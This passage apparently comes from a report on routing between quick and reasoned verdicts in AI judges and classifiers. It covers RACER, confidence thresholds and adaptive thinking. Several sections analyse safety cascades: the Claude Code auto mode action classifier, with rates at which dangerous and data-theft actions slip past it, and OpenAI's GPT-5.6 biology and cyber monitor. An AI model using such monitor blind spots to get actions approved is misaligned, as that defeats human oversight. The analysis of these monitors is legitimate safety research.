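An organisation may care less about the average than about the errors among the answers it accepts without reasoning. Ding and colleagues set the confidence threshold with a statistical test on labelled cases. The test starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it for as long as it can show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among accepted answers is below a target α. Even with no errors at all, this takes at least

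n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

independent accepted cases, which is 59 for a target of 5% and 299 for 1%. At the 5% target, Qwen3.5-27B could answer 24.5% of new decisions directly, with an error rate of 3.9%. The 4-billion-weight version could answer 6.5% and the 9-billion-weight version none. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones, and it can fail by chance. Qwen3.8-27B had an error rate of 10.5% against a target of 10%.

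### RACER

A more direct approach is to train a program called a router to predict how much the model will gain from reasoning and choose the mode before the model answers. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes routers that learn the expected gain by comparing the two modes and turn on reasoning only when the gain exceeds a threshold or budget. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped their judge models mainly with mathematics and code, then built RACER, which applies this kind of routing to choosing the better of two replies.

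The training data contains pairs of replies with a known preference. A model judges each pair in both modes, and the researchers record whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took, with a direct verdict counting as 1. The router reads a numerical summary of the question and both replies, and gives the probability that the model should reason. Its objective is

maximise the share of correct verdicts, subject to average cost ≤ C

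where C is the budget. Training puts a price on each unit of cost. If the price is 0.02 and reasoning costs 10 extra units, the router will roughly favour reasoning when it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 0.2.

A router can go over budget when its cases change. On one of the training sets, reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as a direct verdict, so an average budget of twice the cost of a direct verdict allows reasoning on about 42% of cases. On the test set, reasoning cost 4.7 times as much. Using it on 42% of those cases would bring the average to 0.58 + 0.42 × 4.7, or about 2.5 times the cost of a direct verdict, which is about a quarter over budget.

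RACER guards against this by training for the worst mixture of cases within a set distance of the training data. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In practice, RACER gives extra weight to the cases that went badly:

weight for correctness ∝ exp((average correctness − this case's correctness) / τ)

weight for cost ∝ exp((this case's cost − average cost) / τ)

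Suppose the router's choices lead to three right verdicts and one wrong one. With τ = 1, the wrong one gets 48% of the weight instead of 25%, and with τ = 0.5 it gets 71%. This reweighting prepares the router for a different mixture of familiar cases, but not for a kind of claim that never appeared in training, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two protections separately with a budget of 2. When the test cases were more expensive than the router's training cases, protecting the cost kept spending within budget but gave lower accuracy than the other versions. When the test cases were cheaper, every version stayed within budget, and protecting correctness gave the highest accuracy.

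In the main experiment, the judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. On cases like those in its training data, RACER matched or beat always reasoning with about half the computation. On three unfamiliar benchmarks with a budget of 4, it reached 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0%, between 0.6 and 1.1 points above the best of three rival routers, though for two of the judges it used more computation than that rival. In another test with the 4-billion-weight judge, raising the budget from 2 to 3 added 1.2 points, and raising it again to 4 added nothing.

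The researchers also proved that training converges on a single best policy, but the proof assumes a simpler class of routers than the four-layer neural network they used. They warn that too much protection makes the router use reasoning less often. An insurer would also need a large set of claims with reliable verdicts, each judged both with and without step-by-step reasoning. RACER used 40,000 training pairs.

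### Two-stage classifiers in use

Developers already run cascades on a large scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a programming assistant may carry out an action, such as deleting files. The first stage gives a one-token verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is "block", the same model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. The table gives the published error rates in per cent.

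| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real) | Data theft allowed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

If nearly all actions are harmless, the second stage runs on about 8.5% of them. If each reasoned answer takes 20 units, the average action would take 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units. The 17% is based on about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

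Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later compared the classifier with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one planted dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

OpenAI uses a similar design to monitor GPT-5.6. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a model that reasons then decides whether to block the response. On deliberately difficult test cases, the whole system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how many legitimate users the system blocks.

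A cascade also limits the damage that a poor second stage can do. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of systems that look for made-up citations, the first stage settled 882 of 1,119 cases. The slower second stage tends to raise false alarms when it handles every case, but here it handled only 237. Reasoning also does not guarantee a better second opinion. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons from a written policy.

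### Reviewing flagged cases or passed cases

Anthropic's second stage reviewed only the actions that the first stage had flagged, so it could not catch the 6.6% of dangerous actions that the first stage allowed. It cleared some of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, which is why the miss rate rose.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for security testing, explains that if two stages make independent errors and both must flag a case, their recalls multiply and so do their false positive rates. Two stages that each have 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would together have 81% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

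The second stage helps less the more errors it shares with the first, and not at all if it simply repeats the first. Anthropic's second stage uses the same model as its first and still removed about 95% of the false alarms, so *Agentic Security* goes too far when it argues that two prompts to the same model are one detector with extra delay.

A cascade can catch more bad cases than its fast stage alone only if the slow stage reviews cases that the fast stage passed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calculates the effect for a filter on requests that include images. When the slow stage reviewed the passed requests and either stage could flag one, recall rose from 88.0% to 92.3%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 4.3%. But the slow stage had to review 58.1% of all requests, so the cascade was only 1.7 times more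 efficient than using the slow stage on everything. The paper also warns about an earlier implementation that combined the small workload of reviewing only flagged requests with the high recall of letting either stage flag a request, since no single cascade can have both.

Which cases to reason about depends on which error is worse. An insurer worried about wrongly denying the laptop claim can have the system reason only about denials, though it will still pay the bad claims that the first stage approves. In triage, where missed emergencies matter most, the system should review the cases that look safe. If the first stage put 70% of patients at level 3, 4 or 5, reasoning about those patients would take 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 15 units per patient on average, not much less than the 20 for always reasoning.

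*HydroJEV* (2026), a system that looks for cyber-attacks and faults in water networks, has a way to reduce that cost. It accepts a quick verdict of "harmless" from Jev only if a second method agrees, and sends all other cases to a slower language model. A hospital could use a simple rule as the second method, such as flagging any adult pulse above 100. If the model placed the diabetic patient at level 4 with near certainty, the rule would still flag him, and the system would reason about his case. The rule would miss a patient with a heart attack and a normal pulse.

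### Models that choose how long to think

Some models decide how much to reason, so they don't need a separate router. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a model to make this decision on mathematics, science and programming problems. The simplest was a prompt that told the model to match its effort to the problem. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Full thinking | Thinking off or minimal | Model chooses |
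|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8 | 18.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 | 42.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4 | 24.5 | 32.9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5 | 27.0 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 74.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9 | 72.3 | 80.8 |

This method beat both fixed settings on only three of the six models, and on two others it was less accurate than full thinking, although Ning and colleagues describe it as consistently offering the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens. Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 5,500 tokens with thinking off, so the middle column doesn't show direct answers.

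Training can make a model's choice of whether to reason more sensitive to difficulty. The model in *When2Think* (2026) reasoned about roughly 20% of the easiest competition mathematics problems and over 70% of the hardest. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of a similar set. The training method matters, though. *Ada-RS* (2026) trained a model to decide how to use software tools, and the model still thought every time when trained with a common method that teaches it to prefer some replies over others.

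These results are weak evidence about judgement, where a hard case can look easy. The closest evidence comes from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on what people in a story know or believe. When a model wrote a phrase that usually starts another round of checking, the researchers stopped its reasoning and made it answer. This raised the accuracy of one 32-billion-weight model from 57.1% to 70.1%. They concluded that most reasoning models use the wrong amount of reasoning for such questions, especially complex ones.

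Models can also reason too little, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done in Basu's test on patient records. Ding and colleagues measured the effect of length by cutting Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning short. Accuracy was 62.2% with no reasoning, 62.7% after 256 tokens, 77.4% after 1,024 and 82.7% at full length. Many of the decisions in their test take several steps, so judgements with fewer steps might need less reasoning.

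In the same study, stopping once the model was confident gave 81.6% accuracy with 72% of the tokens that full reasoning used. However, the model's raw confidence rose faster than its accuracy as it reasoned, so the researchers had to correct the confidence separately at each length. A system that stopped at a fixed raw confidence would tend to stop too early. In a triage department, it might stop just after the model had wrongly settled on indigestion.
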